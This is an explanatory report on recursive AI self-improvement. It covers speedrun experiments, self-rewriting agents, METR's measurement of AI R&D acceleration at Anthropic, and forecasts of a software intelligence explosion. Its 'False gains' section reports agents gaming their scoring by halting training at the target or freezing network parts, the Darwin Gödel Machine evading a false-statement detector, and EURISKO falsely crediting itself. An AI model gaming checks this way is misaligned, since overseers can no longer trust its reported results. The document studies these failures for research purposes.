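### A gain in the system's own training

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, sped up training for Gemini, the family of models it runs on. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores them, and an evolutionary algorithm selects among the results. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the system made one matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by about 1 percent.

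These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. On a three-month training run, a 1 percent saving is less than a day. The feedback is also weak, because a slightly shorter run does not make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement.

Still, small gains add up, and a superintelligence could look for them in every part of the training process at once. How much it could improve its algorithms this way depends largely on how easy further gains are to find after people have found the obvious ones.

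### Agents in the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is a good test of whether AI systems can improve algorithms because people have already optimised it heavily. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran six agents starting from the contest's 78th record, a program that trains the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on running its own model and on experiments, for which it had 32 H100 chips.

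GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedups that held up when re-tested. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1 percent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. These were one-off gains because the agents did not run on the model they were learning to train.

METR compares agents with people by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same speed-up. Agents would achieve a larger speed-up than people only on budgets below this horizon. The result depends heavily on the human labour cost of a 1 percent speed-up, which METR estimates at roughly $2,500 but considers very uncertain.

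| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the two models' ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The maintainer's favorite was a cleverer improvement, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of training and then rewriting the code that loads the data.

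The agents and the human contestants also used their resources very differently. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. Two leading human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR attributes part of the agents' heavy spending to its own set-up, which gave them all 32 chips the whole time. A system short of chips needs to work more like the human contestants, and the contestants' success is weak evidence that good researchers can manage with few experiments, at least on small models.

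Most of the contest's early speed-up came from simple ideas. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) graded the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast. The ideas it graded as shallow or moderate produced a 21-fold speed-up, and the deeper ones only about a further 1.5-fold. Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR graded all four as shallow to moderate, although they were similar to recent human contributions. One of the agents discovered that one of the program's settings had not been taking effect for months.

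Ideas that contestants took directly from outside research made training 6.7 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times for ideas they invented themselves. A superintelligence far ahead of everyone else would have little outside research to draw on, so it would have to invent most of its improvements.

### Newer models and easier starting points

According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the speedrun test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out after the models METR tested. Newer models do better on METR's other tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation. On RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of AI research tasks, agents had beaten people on small budgets but fallen behind on larger ones.

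METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on how much a better model speeds up the same research task. The researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up in the research.

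A feedback loop needs a successor to reach the same improvement sooner, as Fable 5 did. But the comparison can't show how much of Fable 5's advantage came from better algorithms, because Anthropic was not limited to a fixed stock of chips when developing it. People also did part of the work, so the figure does not directly apply to a system working alone.

Anthropic tests its own models on speeding up the training of a small AI model, a task that produces far larger speedups. Claude Mythos 5 made the training 69.61 times as fast, according to Data Science Dojo's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The starting program must therefore have spent more than 98 percent of its time on work that better code could avoid.

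The speedrun is the better guide to what a superintelligence would face, because it would start with algorithms that capable researchers had already refined. METR similarly points out that an agent may do well on textbook problems in AI research benchmarks and still be unable to improve a highly optimised algorithm.

### Training a model with a limited number of chips

In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents had the broader job of training a language model, each with up to 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour on one AI chip). The study compared their models with NVIDIA Instruct, a model from the chip company NVIDIA. The best agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76 percent of the gap with NVIDIA's model across 12 benchmarks, and the worst closed 32 percent. On eight of the benchmarks, no agent's model beat NVIDIA's.

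Agents that used more hardware did not produce better models. The correlation between GPU-hours and human ratings of the models was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people rated its model above those of two agents that used about 1,000 each. But this comparison is between different agents, and any one of them might have done better with more chips.

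Some agents stop long before their resources run out. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs that each ended with more than half of the model-use budget unspent. In one, the agent took 14 hours or less to rule out all six approaches it considered, then never changed course although 110 hours remained. The paper also mentions PostTrainBench, a benchmark on which agents improve a language model after its initial training. According to the benchmark's leaderboard, somebody had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

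Current agents use their budgets poorly, a weakness that a superintelligence would probably not share. The agents often failed to use the chips they had, so these experiments are a bad guide to when a shortage of chips would start to limit research.

### Agents that rewrite agents

Weco's AIDE², released in July 2026, comes closer to a full loop. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on problems such as machine learning and low-level chip code. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the paper on the system, every version of the inner agent gets the same budget and is graded on a private set of tests. The language models also stay fixed, with Claude Opus 4.7 running the outer agent and Gemini 3 Flash the inner one, so only the scaffolding can improve.

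The system ran for eight days without human help and completed 100 rounds. It rejected about nine in ten of the proposed changes and kept seven successively better versions. On three benchmarks not used in the process, the result beat an agent that Weco's engineers had spent two years tuning by hand. These figures come from Weco, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes that others have not yet fully reproduced them.

Weco claims only Level 1 for this run. To test for Level 2, it gave an improved version the outer agent's job. The new improver reached good results faster, but its best result was no better than before. A faster improver is useful on limited hardware because it leaves time and chips for other work. But if every improver reaches the same best result, the gains do not compound. One likely reason the best result did not improve is that the language models were unchanged.

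A different experiment found a benefit from improving the system that makes the improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent reads its own code and records of its failures, rewrites the code, and then takes a coding test. The researchers also tried a version in which the agent making the changes stayed the same. The table gives the scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to fix.

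| | SWE-bench score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% |
| Best result with a fixed improver | 39.0% |
| Best result when the improver evolves too | 50.0% |

Letting the improver evolve added 11 of the 30 points gained. This is better evidence for a recursive gain than anything in the other experiments, but it doesn't establish that the gains were speeding up, which would require knowing how much each round added.

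An agent that is good at a task may also be a poor starting point for further improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that agents' scores on coding tests did not match their potential to improve themselves, and proposed judging an agent by how well its descendants do. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps some low-scoring versions because their descendants sometimes turn out to be the best. AIDE² selected its versions by their task scores, which may be another reason its improved agent was not much better at making improvements.

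### Systems that change their own models

A superintelligence could modify its underlying model. SEAL, a system from MIT, lets a language model plan its own training on new information, including which training examples to generate and how long to train on them. The system trains the model on each plan, tests it, and rewards it for plans that work. After two rounds, accuracy in an experiment on absorbing new knowledge had risen from 32.7 to 47.0 percent.

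SEAL improves how the model learns as well as what it knows, which makes it more recursive than ordinary training. It also takes a lot of computation, because judging a single plan requires a round of fine-tuning and a full test. Repeated changes to the model can also make it lose older abilities. Both problems would be worse on limited hardware, since each trial takes more computation as the model gets larger.

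In another system, R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems and another copy solves them. The problem-setter earns the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, which keeps the problems close to the limit of the solver's ability. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests by 6.49 points. But the system had no outside source of correct answers, so its errors built up. After several rounds, its answers to its own problems became less reliable and its performance fell.

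### How much later rounds gain

R-Zero's decline is an extreme case. In METR's speedrun test, the newer models kept finding improvements, but each doubling of spending added only about as much speed-up as the one before.

Suppose an agent improves an algorithm by 0.25 percent each time total spending doubles, and has reached 1.5 percent after spending $10,000. Another 1 percent would take four more doublings, bringing the total to $160,000. Using such gains to make the agent itself more efficient would make almost no difference, because each one would cut its running costs by only 0.25 percent, while the next gain would cost twice as much.

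The human contestants' returns diminished much less. METR estimates that each 1 percent speed-up kept taking them about 16 hours of work as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If returns were this steady across AI research in general, β would be close to zero and a fully automated loop would accelerate sharply.

METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range. Its estimate also omits background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year, so the true effort may have risen without appearing in the figures.

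METR explains the difference between people and agents by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches does well at first but then runs out of apples, and running it again does not help. A superintelligence could reach at least as high as people can, so the human results are probably the better guide to its early returns. How many harder improvements there are to find is a separate question.

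*Infrathon* (2026) tested whether agents build on their earlier work. Two models each tried to make AI software run faster on six tasks. For each model and task, the study compared one long run with the best of several short runs that used the same total GPU-hours. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems.

On single operations, the smallest of the tasks, the best of four short runs did slightly better on average than the long run. Starting again was at least as good as continuing, as one would expect if an agent soon runs out of improvements to a small piece of code. On larger systems, the later hours produced more improvement because there was more to build on. A superintelligence redesigning itself would be working on a very large system, so its early progress could last longer than these small tests suggest.

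*The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, explains that self-improving agents usually slow down or stall once a fixed set of tests can no longer distinguish further improvements. It also presents a method meant to keep improvement going past that point. Some of the slowdown in such experiments may therefore come from tests that are too easy, rather than from a lack of better algorithms to find.

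Experiments with many rounds of improvement are still rare. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. None of the studies it covers establishes that improvement reliably accelerates.

### False gains

An agent that tries enough changes will find some that seem to help only by chance. Suppose it times 650 equally fast variants of a program once each, and the timings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 percent. The luckiest variant will typically seem about 0.9 percent faster than average, which is nearly as large as GPT-5.5's real gain. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 on the speedrun were all noise of this kind.

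METR ran each supposed improvement at least 40 times to cut the random error to about a sixth of that in a single run. Forty runs take less than an hour for an 85-second program but would take ten years for a three-month training run on the same chips, so a superintelligence could not check changes to its own training this way.

Agents also exploit flaws in the scoring. On the speedrun, some stopped training as soon as a measurement reached the target, or froze part of the network just before that point. The maintainer rejected these changes as brittle. When researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false statements, it sometimes evaded the detector instead. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an overview from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, describes an early example in EURISKO, a 1981 program that learned to add itself falsely to the list of discoverers.

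A false gain does more damage in a recursive loop than in a single test, because later rounds build on it. AIDE² reduces this risk by hiding the score that determines which versions are kept. Its early versions reported many false speed-ups on chip code. According to Huxiu, cheating became less common as the system improved but did not disappear.

Jaffe and Sherburn also kept the final test score hidden from the models in TasteVal. They had an AI auditor check every run, confirmed its findings by hand, and found no cheating in the submissions that the leading models chose as final. Good test design evidently helps a great deal with current models, but a superintelligence would be much better at finding flaws in a test, including one it had written itself.

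AI systems can also appear to discover improvements that they remember from training. METR started some agents from a much older speedrun record, but found that the models' training data contained later solutions. A superintelligence working beyond what anyone else knows would have no such solutions to remember.

Other gains are real but disappear on larger models. The speedrun trains a network with 124 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models have. Some improvements do carry over. A contestant invented Muon, a rule for adjusting the network, for the speedrun, and it has since been used to train the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the maintainer expected the agents' tuning of settings to be "less useful for helping out on other models". A system that accepted every improvement it found in small tests could therefore overestimate how quickly it was progressing.

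### Research without a clear score

Nearly all these experiments give the AI system a goal that a computer can check. Much of AI research has no such goal, and models do worse at that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

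Current agents also tend to avoid the changes that would matter most. Huxiu reports that most agents tested on AI4AI-Bench did not change the core learning algorithm. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an Epoch AI report on the InnovationEval benchmark, Owen answers "No" based on early evidence.

A superintelligence could do these kinds of research better than people can, but it would still have to evaluate its successors. If it could tell whether a new learning algorithm had helped only by training a successor and watching it do research for a while, each round of improvement would take at least that long.

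## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies already use their own models for much of their research. If the software feedback loop has begun to speed up progress, these companies should be improving their models faster than they used to. Unlike a test on a single task, a company's overall pace reflects the whole research process, including the work people still do and the time they spend waiting for experiments.

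### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They saw records of training compute, headcount and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considers this estimate highly uncertain. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team wasn't unanimous.

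The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
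| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of test question difficulty. Changing that distribution can lower the estimate to 1.1, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

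The estimate also depends on models that the public has never used. METR dated these by when most Anthropic employees could start using them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7.

On this index, each doubling of training efficiency adds roughly the same number of points, so a steady rise in points means steady exponential growth. METR's main analysis compares one steady rise with a later, steeper one. A single lasting increase in research speed would produce this change in slope. If the loop were accelerating by itself, the line would keep getting steeper, but a year of scores is too short to distinguish continuing acceleration from a single increase.

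### What else could have caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute grew and raised scores both before and after October 2025, but steady growth produces a steady rise, so compute could explain the steeper rise only if it had started growing faster. Outsiders can't check this, but METR could because it had Anthropic's internal records.

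A larger model could also have caused a one-time jump. The forum writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, and the newer unreleased models are evidence for its view. Still, if part of the rise was a jump, the lasting acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

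Another explanation is a change in training methods. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI scores sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* says that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models show a break of similar size only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first break, so nostalgebraist suggests that the second may have the same cause as the first, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later at Anthropic.

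This fits the public scores well, and METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI. If the pace has doubled, an 80 percent share means that without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR calls the 80 percent figure a substantially uncertain judgement, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it.

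According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR in an interview that coding an idea used to take a day or more, so some experiments never got done, but that people now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

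The first researcher's account only partly supports the idea that a superintelligence could speed up its own algorithm design on limited hardware. When AI makes ideas easy to implement, researchers want to run more experiments, which need chips.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

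Of the redacted material, the estimates of algorithmic progress matter most here, because they could help separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding, so readers can't check whether experiments were becoming the bottleneck.

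The full evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free in the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

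### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its work rose during 2026. In April, the company said that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also said it was less confident in that assessment than before, because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further gains.

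The private version of the August report put the speed-up closer to a doubling than the public version suggested. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company passes when its capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, thinks Anthropic already meets it.

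METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From lines of code to research

Most of the larger figures from AI companies measure something narrower than research progress. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of just suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged.

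Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much extra research it represents. In his simplest model,

*increase in a researcher's output = M^s*

where *M* is the increase in code output and *s* is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and *s* at one half, a researcher gets 2.83 times as much done. This assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code.

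The result hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers would move their time away from coding, and code output could rise eightfold only if AI had made coding more than 20 times as fast. The time saved would go into other research, so their total output would still rise about 2.75-fold.

The share of time researchers spent on coding matters much more. Kwa uses one half because the people he asked mostly found it reasonable. If the share were one third, the same formula would give exactly 2.

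Other adjustments lower the estimate. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which brings the estimate down to between about 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for this brings the estimate to around 2. People may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa mentions colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical method for one check. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

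Research also needs compute, so a company whose researchers get 2.5 times as much done progresses less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is roughly proportional to *labour^0.55 × compute^0.45*. Under this formula, a 2.5-fold gain in labour alone speeds up research about 1.7-fold, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain. Kwa's estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace.

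### From faster progress back to labour

Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's doubling and asking how much AI must be helping each researcher. Capability scores rise because of both better algorithms and more training compute, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must more than double to double the overall growth rate. She estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, which corresponds to algorithms having supplied between two thirds and one half of the earlier growth. She then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

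Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally. The required speed-up in labour is then the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so making algorithms progress 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Her final estimate is a labour speed-up of roughly 10 times, as if every researcher had ten working days for each calendar day.

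This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls on the company's chat system in October, when they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But the match depends heavily on assuming that labour and compute matter equally. If labour's share is one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's budget, the same speed-up in algorithms would need 8 to 27 times the labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

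### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers believed AI had made them faster. The models were much weaker then, and the developers had less practice with them, so the slowdown probably no longer applies. The developers' mistake is still a reason to doubt self-reported speedups in surveys.

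Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) in May 2026 estimated that AI made them 3 times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The estimates may differ because people choose tasks that matter less, or spend the time saved waiting for others.

In Anthropic's own March 2026 survey, the median answer was that AI tools made respondents 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make the tools as valuable to the company as having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without them. According to the essay, a gain that large is very unlikely.

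METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that could affect the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The next table compares the figures for 2026. Measures closer to the progress of the models themselves tend to give lower figures.

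| What the figure measures | Increase |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's speed at their own work, from October chat polls | 12× |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, second quarter | 8× |
| Anthropic staff's output, from a March survey | 4× |
| Output of an Anthropic researcher, inferred from code | 2.5× |
| Value of technical workers' output, from METR's survey | 1.4–2× |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability scores | 1.9× |

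The larger figures could still be right despite the differences. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times as fast still has to wait for it to run, and the experiment may not lead to a better model.

### Google DeepMind's different result

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

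AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only one of them appears to have clearly accelerated. The share of code that AI writes is evidently a poor guide to how fast a company's models improve. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold, but this also measures how much AI the company uses, not what it gains from using it.

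A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He may have been referring to models released after the October analysis, or to faster releases rather than larger improvements. The reported remark includes no measurement, so the October finding is better evidence for the period it covers.

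The two companies' results could also both be right. They use different indexes. Anthropic may also have found better ways to use AI in research, or it may have started from a slower pace. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as one reason its estimate might be too high.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can double a company's pace without producing a loop that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that continues when people, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. They used the total-elasticity condition from their growth model to estimate whether AI research had reached that point.

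They found that each one-point rise in the ECI has to increase research productivity by at least 15 percent. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so 15 percent per point compounds to 88 percent per doubling. Research therefore has to become nearly twice as productive each time efficiency doubles, which is roughly what it takes to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, their estimate of the actual increase since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent per point, which compounds to 47 percent over 4.5 points. If 15 percent per point is just enough to keep the pace steady, then at 9 percent each doubling of efficiency would take about 27 percent longer than the last. On fixed hardware, the loop would fade about as fast as in the fading example in the section on growth models.

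Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and stress that the data and the model are very uncertain. They also find ample evidence that the 9 percent figure has been rising, so the loop could pass the threshold soon.

Their paper came out in September, before METR's assessment, but the later figures don't clearly change the result. According to dprkay, AECI scores have recently risen at about 29 points a year. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as a point on Epoch's, and staff became 12 times as productive within that one year, productivity would have risen 9 percent per point. The figure would be lower if some of the gain came earlier, and lower still after counting the compute that research also needs. For a rate of 15 percent per point, research productivity would have had to rise about 58-fold in the year.

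So even very high reported gains from AI are compatible with a feedback loop that would fade if the number of chips and staff stopped growing. Anthropic can still accelerate because both are still growing. More compute makes the models better, better models help the researchers more, and hiring adds to both effects.

This calculation is less informative about a superintelligence. Present AI systems mostly help people, who still do much of the work. When AI takes over the last few tasks that only people could do, productivity might rise much more per point than it does now, because the other work would no longer have to wait for people. Once a superintelligence does all the research, that gain has already happened, and further points have to come from better or more numerous AI researchers.

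### How much of the speed-up needs more chips

Nobody has observed any of these companies working on a fixed stock of chips. METR found that growth in training compute did not speed up, but that does not show that Anthropic could have done without the growth.

Cotra's assumptions give a rough idea of how fast capability scores would rise if training compute stopped growing. If algorithms supplied half of the old growth in scores and now improve three times as fast, they supply 1.5 of the new pace of 2, with the old pace set at 1. Growing training compute supplies the other 0.5. Without that growth in compute, scores would at first rise at three quarters of today's pace. If algorithms supplied two thirds of the old growth, that figure would be about five sixths.

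Those figures are probably too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because its experimental compute would stop growing, and so would any gains that depend on scale. Kwa puts compute growth at threefold a year, which alone increases total research input by a factor of about 1.6 every year in Greenblatt's formula. The company would lose that increase from the first year onwards.

METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, including large numbers of agents whose use has grown along with the supply of hardware. On fixed hardware, these agents would compete with experiments and training for chips. More efficient inference would reduce this competition, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it has done so at Anthropic.

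Measured progress also depends on the kind of task. METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, on which recent models have improved partly by working for longer and trying more things. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. If so, capability under tight limits may have grown more slowly than the headline scores, although a single test is weak evidence for that.

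The companies' experience is more encouraging for a system that can obtain more hardware. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and notes that this gives them more money for compute. Better models have helped these companies pay for more chips, which then helped them produce better models.

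## Forecasts of how fast and how far the loop would run

The companies' figures cover AI helping with research, and there are only forecasts of what would happen once AI did all of it. The most detailed forecast for a fixed stock of chips is Davidson and Houlden's simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here is the amount made per year from 2020 to 2024 through both better software and more or better chips, although all the gains in the simulation come from software.

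### How the simulation works

The simulation starts when AI replaces every human researcher at one company. Each person is replaced by 30 AI researchers, who are no more able but think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The AI researchers are not superintelligent at the start, though they may become so during the simulation.

Progress then follows a version of the growth model with a ceiling added:

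*length of the next doubling = length of the last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))*

- *r* is the return to research labour alone, with experimental compute fixed.
- *p* is how strongly the pace responds to extra labour. At the median value of 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress 23 percent faster.

"Software" doubles with any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Forethought assumes that software, by this measure, has recently doubled every three months. Each doubling lowers *r* by the same amount until *r* reaches zero at the ceiling.

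Forethought also assumes that full automation would immediately speed up software progress, by a median of 8 times and a range of 2 to 32. Five AI researchers guessed how much the 900-fold increase in labour, from 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up overall progress. Their average answer implies a tenfold jump for software. A standard economic formula gives a 15-fold jump, because the extra researchers speed up the work only 2.8-fold, since they partly duplicate each other's work, and the faster thinking speeds it up another 5.5-fold. Forethought chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

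Forethought's median estimate for *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raises it to about 4 to include greater capability and gains after initial training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because experimental compute stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for algorithms that suit ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because later gains should be harder to find.

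The reduction from 4 to 3 is small. Ho and Whitfill divided by three to make the same correction, which here would lower the final figure to about 0.5. With that figure, the simulated company would make only about 1.2 years of progress in its first year, even after an eightfold jump.

### Which parameter matters most

Forethought ran the simulation many times with values picked at random from these ranges. It didn't rank the parameters, but its equations are simple enough to solve with one value changed at a time. With every parameter at its median, the company makes about 4.3 years of progress in the first year. The table shows the result when one parameter is moved to either end of its range.

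| Parameter | Range | First-year progress at the low end | First-year progress at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research labour (*r*) | 0.4–3.6 | 0.9 years | 10.9 years |
| Initial jump in pace | 2×–32× | 1.1 years | 6.5 years |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6–16 | 3.3 years | 5.1 years |
| Response to extra labour (*p*) | 0.15–0.6 | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |

The returns matter most, followed by the initial jump. The ceiling makes little difference in the first year at the median *r*, but it matters a great deal when *r* is high. The top right figure is 10.9 because by then the company has used nearly all of the 11 years available.

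In the median case, the loop itself adds little speed. Most of the speedup comes from replacing people with many fast AI researchers, a jump that would already have happened by the time a superintelligence existed. The pace peaks after about five months at only 1.3 times its level just after the jump, and by the end of the year it has fallen to about two thirds of that level.

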